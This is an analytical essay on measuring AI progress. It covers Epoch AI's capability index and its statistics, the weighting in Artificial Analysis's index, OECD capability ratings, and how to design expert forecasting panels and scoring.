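Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this equation for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

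A model's capability is its ECI, and a benchmark's difficulty is in the same units, as in the toy case. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and it depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

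Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. It does not use release dates or training compute, so if the index rises steadily over time, that is not because of an assumption in the method.

The equation does not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty would give the same predictions, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale once set the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100 degrees. These two scores have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's uncertainty is relative to them.

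A model gets a score only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90% after adjusting all benchmarks to a common range. Results outside that band give little information about how capable the model is. Once a model qualifies, all its results count toward its score.

The fit produces thousands of complete sets of plausible values. A model's published ECI is its average across these sets, and its 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of its values. If the equation is right, there is a 90% chance that the model's capability is inside the interval. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives direct comparison of models as one reason for adopting this approach. Epoch can calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another as the share of sets in which it is ahead. This is better than checking whether two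 intervals overlap, because much of the error is common to both models.

For its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI still used its older method, which repeats the fit on random resamples of the data. The top four models were almost level:

| Model | ECI on 1 September 2026 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
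| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra then raised the record to 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Hong notes that newer versions of both, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, have since taken the top two places. An assessment should copy the current value and interval from Epoch's live page just before publication and record the date, because Epoch also revises the scores of older models.

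### When the tests at the top run out

Although an index has no maximum score, each benchmark in it does. The table below applies Epoch's equation to three levels of capability and shows how precisely a single benchmark score can estimate a model's capability. The estimates assume that scores on both benchmarks typically vary by ten percentage points around the halfway mark and by less near the ends of the scale, as in Epoch's statistical model.

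| Capability | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Typical error from that score | Expected score on WeirdML | Typical error from that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 72% | 2.1 ECI points | 59% | 5.1 ECI points |
| 162 | 97% | 5.6 ECI points | 79% | 6.1 ECI points |
| 167 | 99% | 9.3 ECI points | 85% | 7.0 ECI points |

ARC-AGI is by far the more informative of the two tests for a model at GPT-5's level, but the less informative for a model with an ECI of 167. At that level, the difference between scoring 98% and 99% corresponds to more than three ECI points, and a few careless mistakes determine which score a model gets. Faulty questions add to the problem. If 5% of the questions on a benchmark like ARC-AGI had wrong answer keys, a perfect model would score 95%, which on its own would suggest an ECI of about 159.

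New, harder benchmarks are therefore needed to extend the scale upward. If they arrive too slowly, the intervals at the top get wider. In Epoch's September data, the interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which is close to an anchor, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. Part of the difference is due to distance from the anchors, but several tests that used to separate the best models, including GPQA Diamond and Tier 4 of FrontierMath, now barely do so.

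The inclusion rule could also become a problem eventually, because a model needs four results to get an index score, and a benchmark stops counting once the model's expected score on it passes 90%. That happens at a capability of about 156 for ARC-AGI and about 173 for WeirdML. If Epoch ran short of hard tests, a sufficiently strong model would have fewer than four results that count and would get no index score.

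The difficulty of a new benchmark is also poorly known at first. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model had done badly on them, and scores near zero provide little information about the capability needed to score 50%. The first models to do well on a new benchmark may therefore get ECI scores that are later revised down. To warn readers, an assessment can publish, beside the top ECI, the number of benchmarks on which that model scored between 10% and 90%.

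### What the method has found about the pace of progress

The method comes from the paper by Ho and colleagues, whose estimate of algorithmic progress appeared earlier. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predicted scores explained an average of 81% of the variation in the real ones.

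The best available model's score had been rising by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The paper extended this trend three years ahead, to October 2028. The projection can now be roughly checked against ECI scores. The two ECI anchors are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points, and the trend implied a top score of about 164 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, slightly higher but within the range of 162 to 167 implied by the interval.

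Straight-line forecasts miss changes of pace, though. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend using only data available in September 2024, their forecast for the following year was slightly too low. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, and every later record-holder in the data was a reasoning model.

They also tested whether the index could detect an acceleration soon after it began. They simulated benchmark scores for a scenario in which capability suddenly starts growing twice as fast. They then fitted a line with one bend to the best models' estimated capabilities, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope at least doubled after the bend. With realistic noise, this method detected the acceleration within two to three months.

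But the test also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations that had no acceleration, and in 54% under the worst conditions. Suppose that a real doubling of the pace begins in one year out of ten and the test never misses one. Over a century, the test would raise ten true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than one in four would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the test as a prompt for further investigation. An assessment shouldn't announce an acceleration on this evidence alone.

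On the real data, the bend fell in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95 and just below the alarm's threshold. In another analysis of the index, Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the same month, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. The agreement is useful because METR uses its own tasks and a different unit, although the two accelerations differ considerably in size. In its September analysis, Epoch finds that the top ECI has risen in a straight line since reasoning models arrived. The index therefore supports the claim that progress sped up in 2024, but not the claim that it was still speeding up in the summer of 2026.

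### An index with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis, the company mentioned earlier for dropping SWE-Bench Pro, builds its index in a simpler way. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average, and the company chooses the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in version 5.0.1, in four categories worth 25% each:

| Category | Evaluation | Task | Weight |
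|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from business projects that last several weeks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
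| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual recall (10%) and not making up answers (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | A 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam | 10% |

A model's index depends on how the categories are weighted, and no fact about the model determines which weights are right. The AI researcher Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4, a French model, scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. Its index is the average of these scores, 26. If knowledge work counted for 40% and the other categories for 20% each, the same scores would give 29.

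AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, which the company has to convert to percentages. Judges compare pairs of submissions, and each model's wins and losses determine its rating, as in chess. The company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 25% and 2,500 is the maximum. Because ratings shift as new models are added, the company freezes a model's rating when it adds the model to the index. The ECI avoids this conversion by leaving out benchmarks that have only Elo ratings.

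The company also runs every model through the tests under the same conditions. This avoids two weaknesses of the ECI, which lacks results for some models on some tests and takes some scores from developers. But because the index is a weighted average, every score falls when the company replaces saturated evaluations with harder ones.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. A week after the model's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of the index, on which the same model scored 60. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade the answers, which raised scores slightly, and ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63. Its November page gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65. A reader who compared that with Fable 5's 64.9 on the earlier version would conclude that Anthropic had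 made no progress in five months.

Fable 5's scores may partly measure the ability of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's safety filters block some prompts, and an evaluator can either count these as failures or pass them to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis passed prompts on in about 8% of tasks. Both choices are defensible, but the evaluator should state its choice on the chart.

For an annual series, the ECI is the better choice because its method is meant to keep working when the tests change. The Intelligence Index works well as a snapshot of models released in the same few months and scored under one version. Its approach to weights is also worth copying for an assessment with a particular audience. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for single professions, with weights based on how often each capability comes up in that field's real tasks.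 The finance and accounting index gives 30% of the weight to long computer-based tasks and 25% to business knowledge. A labour ministry could defend those weights more easily than four equal ones.

### Uneven skills behind one number

A single score is a fair summary if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean that two tests put the models in exactly the same order. The correlation was only slightly lower for tests from different categories (0.68) than for tests from the same category (0.79). These figures somewhat overstate the case for an index because they cover both weak and strong models, which almost any test can tell apart. The correlation is probably lower among the few models at the frontier.

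The ranking of the two leading models in early autumn 2026 depended on the mix of benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software-engineering benchmarks alone, Lee reports, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. A pool with more coding benchmarks could have put Fable 5.1 first overall.

Those separate figures come from domain-specific versions of the index. These versions keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability from one domain's benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 170 would. The cybersecurity version adds 34 benchmarks that the general index doesn't use and covers some models that have no general score.

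Charting these versions over time can't show which skill is improving fastest, because the two anchor models have the same scores in every domain by definition. If coding had improved three times as much as mathematics between those two models, both charts would show a rise of 20 points. The domain versions are still useful for spotting models that are unusually good at something and sudden jumps by one developer.

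Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in benchmark scores that are lost in a single number. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation between models, then repeats this for the variation that remains. The first combination gave positive weight to all the leading benchmarks and accounted for about half the variation. The second separated models that are good at working with software tools from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the tool-using end were all Claude models, hence "Claudiness". This pattern was only borderline statistically significant.

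The same article offers two explanations for why one dimension covers so much. An underlying ability may improve every skill at once, or the skills may be unrelated and developers may be paying to improve all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, but the difference matters to governments because, in the second case, a rising index is no evidence of progress on work that nobody has built a benchmark or training data for. Claudiness is weak evidence for the second explanation, as is Hong's finding that even the two models at the top of the ECI fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

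In August 2026, another group of researchers published a version of the index with four abilities per model instead of one: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks and traditional question answering. They wanted to place people on the scale too, and one dimension can't do that because most people solve ARC-AGI puzzles easily and do no better than chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge but still below human experts on abstract reasoning.

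The four-ability version predicted withheld scores much better than a single-ability one. But only 6% of the grid had scores, and fitting this version did not give a single answer until the researchers added assumptions, such as that a developer's new models tend to improve on its old ones. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently. Assuming improvement is a serious drawback for an assessment meant to measure whether models are improving. For now, it makes more sense to publish one overall number with the domain scores beside it.

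### Which scores and which benchmarks go in

Developers choose which results to announce, and some of those results end up in the ECI, which could bias it substantially. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks, each of which estimates the model's capability with a random error of five ECI points, and publishes only the best four. On average, those four would put the model about 4.5 points too high, more than three times the 1.4-point gap between first and fourth place in September.

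Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. To counter this, Epoch runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether or not they are flattering. This reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, and the remainder is probably largest for new models that few outsiders have tested. An assessment could ask Epoch for a second version of each top score that leaves out developers' own figures.

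Independent testing doesn't help if a developer has trained a model specifically to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, but it can only choose from those that exist. Ho and colleagues concede that their set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that the method doesn't correct for duplication. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty nearly doubles its influence, although the questions are the same. Standard item response theory would avoid this problem because it uses answers to individual questions, but for many benchmarks only the overall scores are available.

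Benchmarks mostly rank models in the same order, so weighting the index towards mathematics does little harm when two models are ten points apart, but it can easily decide their order when they are two points apart. The simplest check is to recompute the index without the mathematics benchmarks, then without the coding ones, and publish how far the top score moves.

### What one point means

An ECI of 166 means little to readers outside the field, and Epoch AI agrees that a value is meaningless by itself. It can be explained by translating it back into test results. Epoch published scores for three mathematics benchmarks beside an earlier calculation of the index. GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains competition problems, and the FrontierMath results are from Tiers 1–3 before the correction.

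| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

The table also shows why one benchmark can't replace the index. As ECI rose from 130 to 140, models went from failing almost every competition problem to solving three-quarters of them. From 140 to 150, that score barely changed, but the FrontierMath score more than doubled.

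Index scores can also be translated into hours of human work. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores correlated closely with the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Extending this relationship to newer models is risky because METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours.

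The distances between scores pose a deeper problem. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 140 to 150 is in theory as impressive as one from 100 to 110. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ points. In the toy case, going from 50% to 73% counted as much as going from 73% to 88% only because of the S-shaped curve. A different curve would keep the models in the same order but change the gaps between them.

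Whether the index's units stay the same size along the scale matters little for the claim that the best model of 2026 is more capable than the best of 2025, but it matters a great deal for claims about acceleration. Stretching the top of the scale can make steady progress look faster, and compressing it can hide an acceleration. Epoch replies that the slope of the trend has no meaning but changes in the slope do. That is true only if the units stay the same size, which is disputed. An assessment should therefore report a change of pace only if it also appears in a measure with different units, as the 2024 acceleration did.

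### Why Anthropic's index is a separate series

The capability index that Anthropic published with its loss curve in December 2026 looks like the ECI. Both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and several other models score nearly the same on both. GPT-4.5, for example, scores 137 on Anthropic's index and 137.6 in Epoch's September data.

The two scales still differ. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points on Anthropic's index and about 18 on Epoch's. One shared anchor fixes only a single position on the scale, while the size of a point depends on the rest of the calculation. A second shared anchor would bring the scales closer, but they would still space the models differently because each uses its own pool of benchmarks.

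Anthropic's benchmark pool is internal, so outsiders can't recompute the index or check which tests dominate it. If an assessment added Anthropic's score for its unreleased November model to a chart of public ECI scores, readers couldn't tell how much of the jump came from progress and how much from the change of scale. The two indexes need separate charts, with Anthropic's labelled as a developer's own measurement.

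## Asking experts in a repeatable way

An index can cover only skills that have benchmarks. Experts can also judge skills that don't, such as how well a model calms an angry customer, and they can forecast what models will do next year.

An assessment should collect and publish experts' ratings of current AI capability separately from their forecasts, because the two fail in different ways. A rating may rest on a coarse scale or old evidence, and no later event will show whether it was right. Anyone can check a forecast once its date arrives, and recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low.

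### How the OECD rates AI

The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. Each of the nine indicators is a five-level scale for one broad human ability. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as web search, and at level 5 AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. The experts use formal tests and competitions where these exist. They rely more on their own judgement for abilities such as creativity and social interaction, which lack formal tests.

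The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives ratings for the best systems of November 2024:

| Scale | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Wide knowledge and many languages, but weak analytical reasoning and invented facts |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Applies stored knowledge to new cases but does not learn from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Copes with modest changes in lighting and appearance |
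| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing system, found surprising strategies |
| Problem solving | 2 | Older rule-based systems excel in narrow fields, and language models are too unreliable |
| Social interaction | 2 | Good memory of past conversations but limited social perception |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Monitors its own understanding but struggles to evaluate what it knows |
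| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms work in highly controlled settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery and factory robots work in structured settings |

The overview and the methods chapter give different rules for assigning a level. The overview requires a system to have "most aspects" of the capability described at a level, while the methods chapter says that AI at a given level can simulate all of them. The experts placed language models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 for language and chose 3 because the models met most of that level's description. New raters who applied the stricter rule would lower the rating to 2, and AI would appear to have got worse.

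### Whether five levels can register a year's change

Suppose AI takes four years to climb one level on each scale. In a typical year, two or three of the nine ratings would go up. But if the scales move independently, four or more would go up by chance in about one year out of six. If progress became twice as fast, that would happen in about three years out of four. A government that saw four ratings rise in one year therefore couldn't be sure that progress had sped up.

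Language models could improve by a whole level without changing the published creativity rating. That rating is 3 because of AlphaZero, which dates from 2017, and the OECD considers language models typical level 2 systems on the same scale. Separate ratings for each type of system would show such improvements.

To make the scales more sensitive, raters could also count how many statements in the next level's description the best system already meets. If that description has eight statements, the count might rise from two to five in a year even though the rating stays at 3. Raters could re-rate the same saved output from an old model, such as GPT-4o, every year. Because the output is the same, a change in its rating would mean the raters' standards have shifted.

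None of this helps if the ratings are out of date. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026 and a monthly expert survey starting that year. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, from early 2026, still described the indicators as a beta version and called updating them a priority for the year. In June, the project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no new edition of the ratings.

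The page did list *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a May 2026 paper that uses the indicators to estimate which occupations are closest to "current AI capabilities". If the paper relies on the 2024 ratings, they were already 18 months old when it was published. An assessment that quotes the indicators should print "November 2024" beside every level.

### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts monthly about the future of AI. The panel has 339 experts, according to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute also surveys superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, and members of the public.

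LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers, so a LEAP median is not the view of AI researchers in particular.

Events have already made several LEAP forecasts out of date. The coding forecast in the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, and the time-horizon forecast comes from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

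| Question | Survey dates | Median expert forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics? | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |
| What will the best score be on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems? | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed |
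| What will the longest 80% time horizon be at the end of 2026? | 20 April–11 May 2026 | 3.4 hours | METR published a reading of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |

The Millennium Prize forecast is not necessarily a mistake, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. The panellists also interpreted the question in different ways. Some counted any meaningful speed-up of human research as substantial assistance, while others required a contribution that people probably couldn't have made without AI. Many who gave low answers pointed out that the prize's rules require at least two years between publication and award. A panellist who fully expected AI to find a solution in 2026 could therefore have given a very low probability for 2027.

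The coding forecast was clearly too low, but the benchmark is tiny. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the set had 15 problems, and the best models had solved one each when the survey ran. GPT-5.2's score of 33% therefore meant five correct answers, while the panel had expected about two in 2026 and five only by 2030.

The time-horizon forecasts don't fit together well. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The forecast rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 is a little over one doubling in eight months. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, which is a little over one more doubling in three to four years. Medians from separate questions may not describe any one expert's beliefs, but a slowdown that sharp is worth asking the panel about before publication.

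In its April–May 2026 wave, LEAP repeated a question for the first time, nine months after first asking it. The question was how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is the technology of a decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The shift looks small in the average and large in the share. Nobody will be able to score either set of answers before 2040.

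### How earlier forecasts turned out

The institute has a longer record from a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity and related trends. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

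| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the benchmark figures are the chances the groups gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions. Both groups were far below that. But four questions are a small sample, and better language models drove all four results, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

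The forecasters were too optimistic about another technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. An assessment therefore can't assume that a panel will err in the same direction on different subjects.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the algorithm. The choice of questions favored the algorithm somewhat, because many concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Even so, an assessment should print a trend extrapolation beside every expert forecast, so that readers can see what the experts added.

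Extending a trend can also give too low a forecast. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

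In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called the January software forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

METR's November reading for GPT-6 Astra was about one 40-hour work week, near the top of Cotra's January range and far below the February guess. The comparison is only approximate because METR had changed its tasks by then. Still, it suggests that raising the next forecast just because the last one was too low could overcorrect, since forecasters may already have made that adjustment themselves.

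Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from various groups with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. This is a reason to include company researchers on a panel, though they have a financial interest in the answers and may have seen models that other members haven't.

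### What damages a repeated survey

Different kinds of experts can give very different answers. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from the early 2010s in which respondents estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of reaching roughly human-level ability. The median was 90% among people from conferences on artificial general intelligence and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers.

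With gaps that large, a change in who answers can look like a change of opinion. In this invented example, a panel of 100 people estimates the chance that AI will pass some test by 2030. Before the second survey, 30 company researchers replace 30 university researchers. Everyone who stays lowers their estimate by five points, and the newcomers agree with the company researchers already on the panel.

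| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 60 people, all at 20% | 30 people, all at 15% |
| Company researchers | 40 people, all at 60% | 70 people, all at 55% |
| Average of the whole panel | 36% | 43% |
| Median of the whole panel | 20% | 55% |
| Average of the 70 who answered both times | 43% | 38% |

The panel's average rises by seven points and its median by 35, although nobody has become more optimistic. Only the last row shows the real change. LEAP's comparison of the same people across two waves is therefore more informative than comparing two whole waves. It can still mislead if the people who drop out would have changed their minds differently from those who stay.

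The wording of a question can change experts' forecasts more than a year of news does. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In its 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

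Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. The 69-year gap between them is also more than five times as large as the change in the date for tasks since the previous year's survey, when it was 2060. A small edit to the question could therefore have hidden that change completely.

A summary of survey results can misstate the question people answered. LEAP asked respondents what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress would be moderate would also answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute revised the wording in *Introducing LEAP* after a reader objected.

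Experts who rely on the same benchmarks also tend to make the same mistakes. Several LEAP panellists who doubted that AI would soon help solve a Millennium Prize Problem mentioned that models solved less than 10% of FrontierMath's Tier 4. A year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98%. A larger panel does little to reduce an error that its members share:

typical error of the average = s × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

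Here s is the typical error of one expert, n is the number of experts, and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose s is 20 percentage points. If the experts' errors are independent, the average of 277 experts would typically be off by 1.2 points. If the correlation is 0.5, the average would typically be off by 14.2 points, only slightly better than the 14.5 points for a panel of 20. Recruiting people who use different evidence therefore improves an assessment more than recruiting more people.

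### A protocol for an annual panel

An assessment could avoid most of these problems with a panel of about 60 people and the following procedure.

1. Appoint members for three years and replace a third of them each year, so that about 40 people answer in any two consecutive years. Keep the shares of university, company and government researchers fixed, and publish members' financial interests.
2. Repeat about ten core questions word for word, and put new questions in a separate part of the survey. Each core question should name a source, a date and a version, and specify whether unreleased models count. It also needs a rule for what happens if the source stops publishing.
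3. Have members answer alone, within a few days. LEAP's spring 2026 survey was open for three weeks, and METR published the Mythos Preview result three days before it closed, so late respondents could have known more than early ones.
4. Show members the anonymous answers and reasons, then let them revise. This is the Delphi method, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as structured consensus through repeated anonymous feedback. Publish the answers from before and after the discussion.
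5. Publish the whole distribution of answers for each group, and the change among members who answered in both years.
6. Score last year's forecasts in every edition, beside the trend extrapolation.

A core question might be, "What will be the longest 50% time horizon that METR has published by 31 December 2027 for a publicly released model, on the task suite it introduced in November 2026?" If METR replaces the suite before then, the last value on the old suite counts. Members should give a median and a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the answer.

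Members need to answer before they talk to each other because other people's opinions affect even careful forecasters. In January, Cotra put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. Other forecasters said this seemed a bit high. Cotra wrote that 10% felt right "again" after Opus 4.6 came out, which suggests that the other forecasters' comments had some effect.

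Publishing the distribution also lets readers check the summary. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticizes the institute's blog post about another LEAP survey for making superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment's business is human forecasting, so it has an interest in the dispute, and readers can settle it only if they can see the survey answers.

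For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 10% forecast scores 0.81 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. For numerical questions, the assessment can count how often the result exceeds the panel's median. With ten independent questions, nine or more results above the median would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Questions about AI progress are rarely independent, so it will take several editions to establish that a panel is biased.

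AI forecasters could provide another cheap baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots in a summer 2026 competition on the forecasting platform Metaculus, but the margin was not statistically significant. The bots' answers should stay out of the panel's median, because replacing them with better bots each year would change the panel's make-up.

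### Borrowing the IPCC's vocabulary

Panel results eventually have to become sentences, and ordinary words for probability are vague. The UN panel's phrase "potentially accelerating" is compatible with a 10% chance of acceleration and with a 90% chance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, deals with this by giving its authors fixed terms. Its 2010 guidance note defines them as follows:

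| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely" covers everything from 66% to certainty. An AI assessment should therefore also print the panel's median probability and a date by which readers can check the claim. For example, it could say, "It is likely (panel median 74%) that METR will publish a 50% time horizon above 80 hours by December 2027." After several editions, the assessment can report how many of its "likely" statements came true. If only half did, the panel was overconfident.

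The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. This scale suits ratings of what AI can do now, where there may be no probability to give. An assessment might report medium confidence that language models are at level 3 for language if the evidence is good but the experts placed the models right on the threshold.

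Under the IPCC's rules, evidence counts for more when it comes from several independent lines. If 50 experts have all looked at the same Epoch AI charts, their judgments are closer to one line of evidence than to 50.

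## Changing the method without breaking the series

Expert panels change members, and the other measures change too. In 2026, METR replaced its tasks twice and corrected a calculation error, and Epoch AI changed the statistics behind its index. These were mostly improvements, but anyone who compares values from before and after such a change may mistake the change of method for progress.

An assessment can change its method without breaking the series by linking, which places old and new results on one scale using models or tasks that evaluators have measured under both methods. Linking adds uncertainty, called link error, to any comparison across the change. A vintage is the published version of a series as it stood on a given date, before later revisions.

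### The procedure

1. Announce the change before running anything. Name the models that will connect the two methods, and state how large a link error would be too large. Maintainers who settle this after seeing the results can choose whichever method gives the more exciting trend.
2. Measure the same models under both methods. The models should span the whole range of capability in the series. If two things change at once, such as the tasks and the software, test each change separately on a few models.
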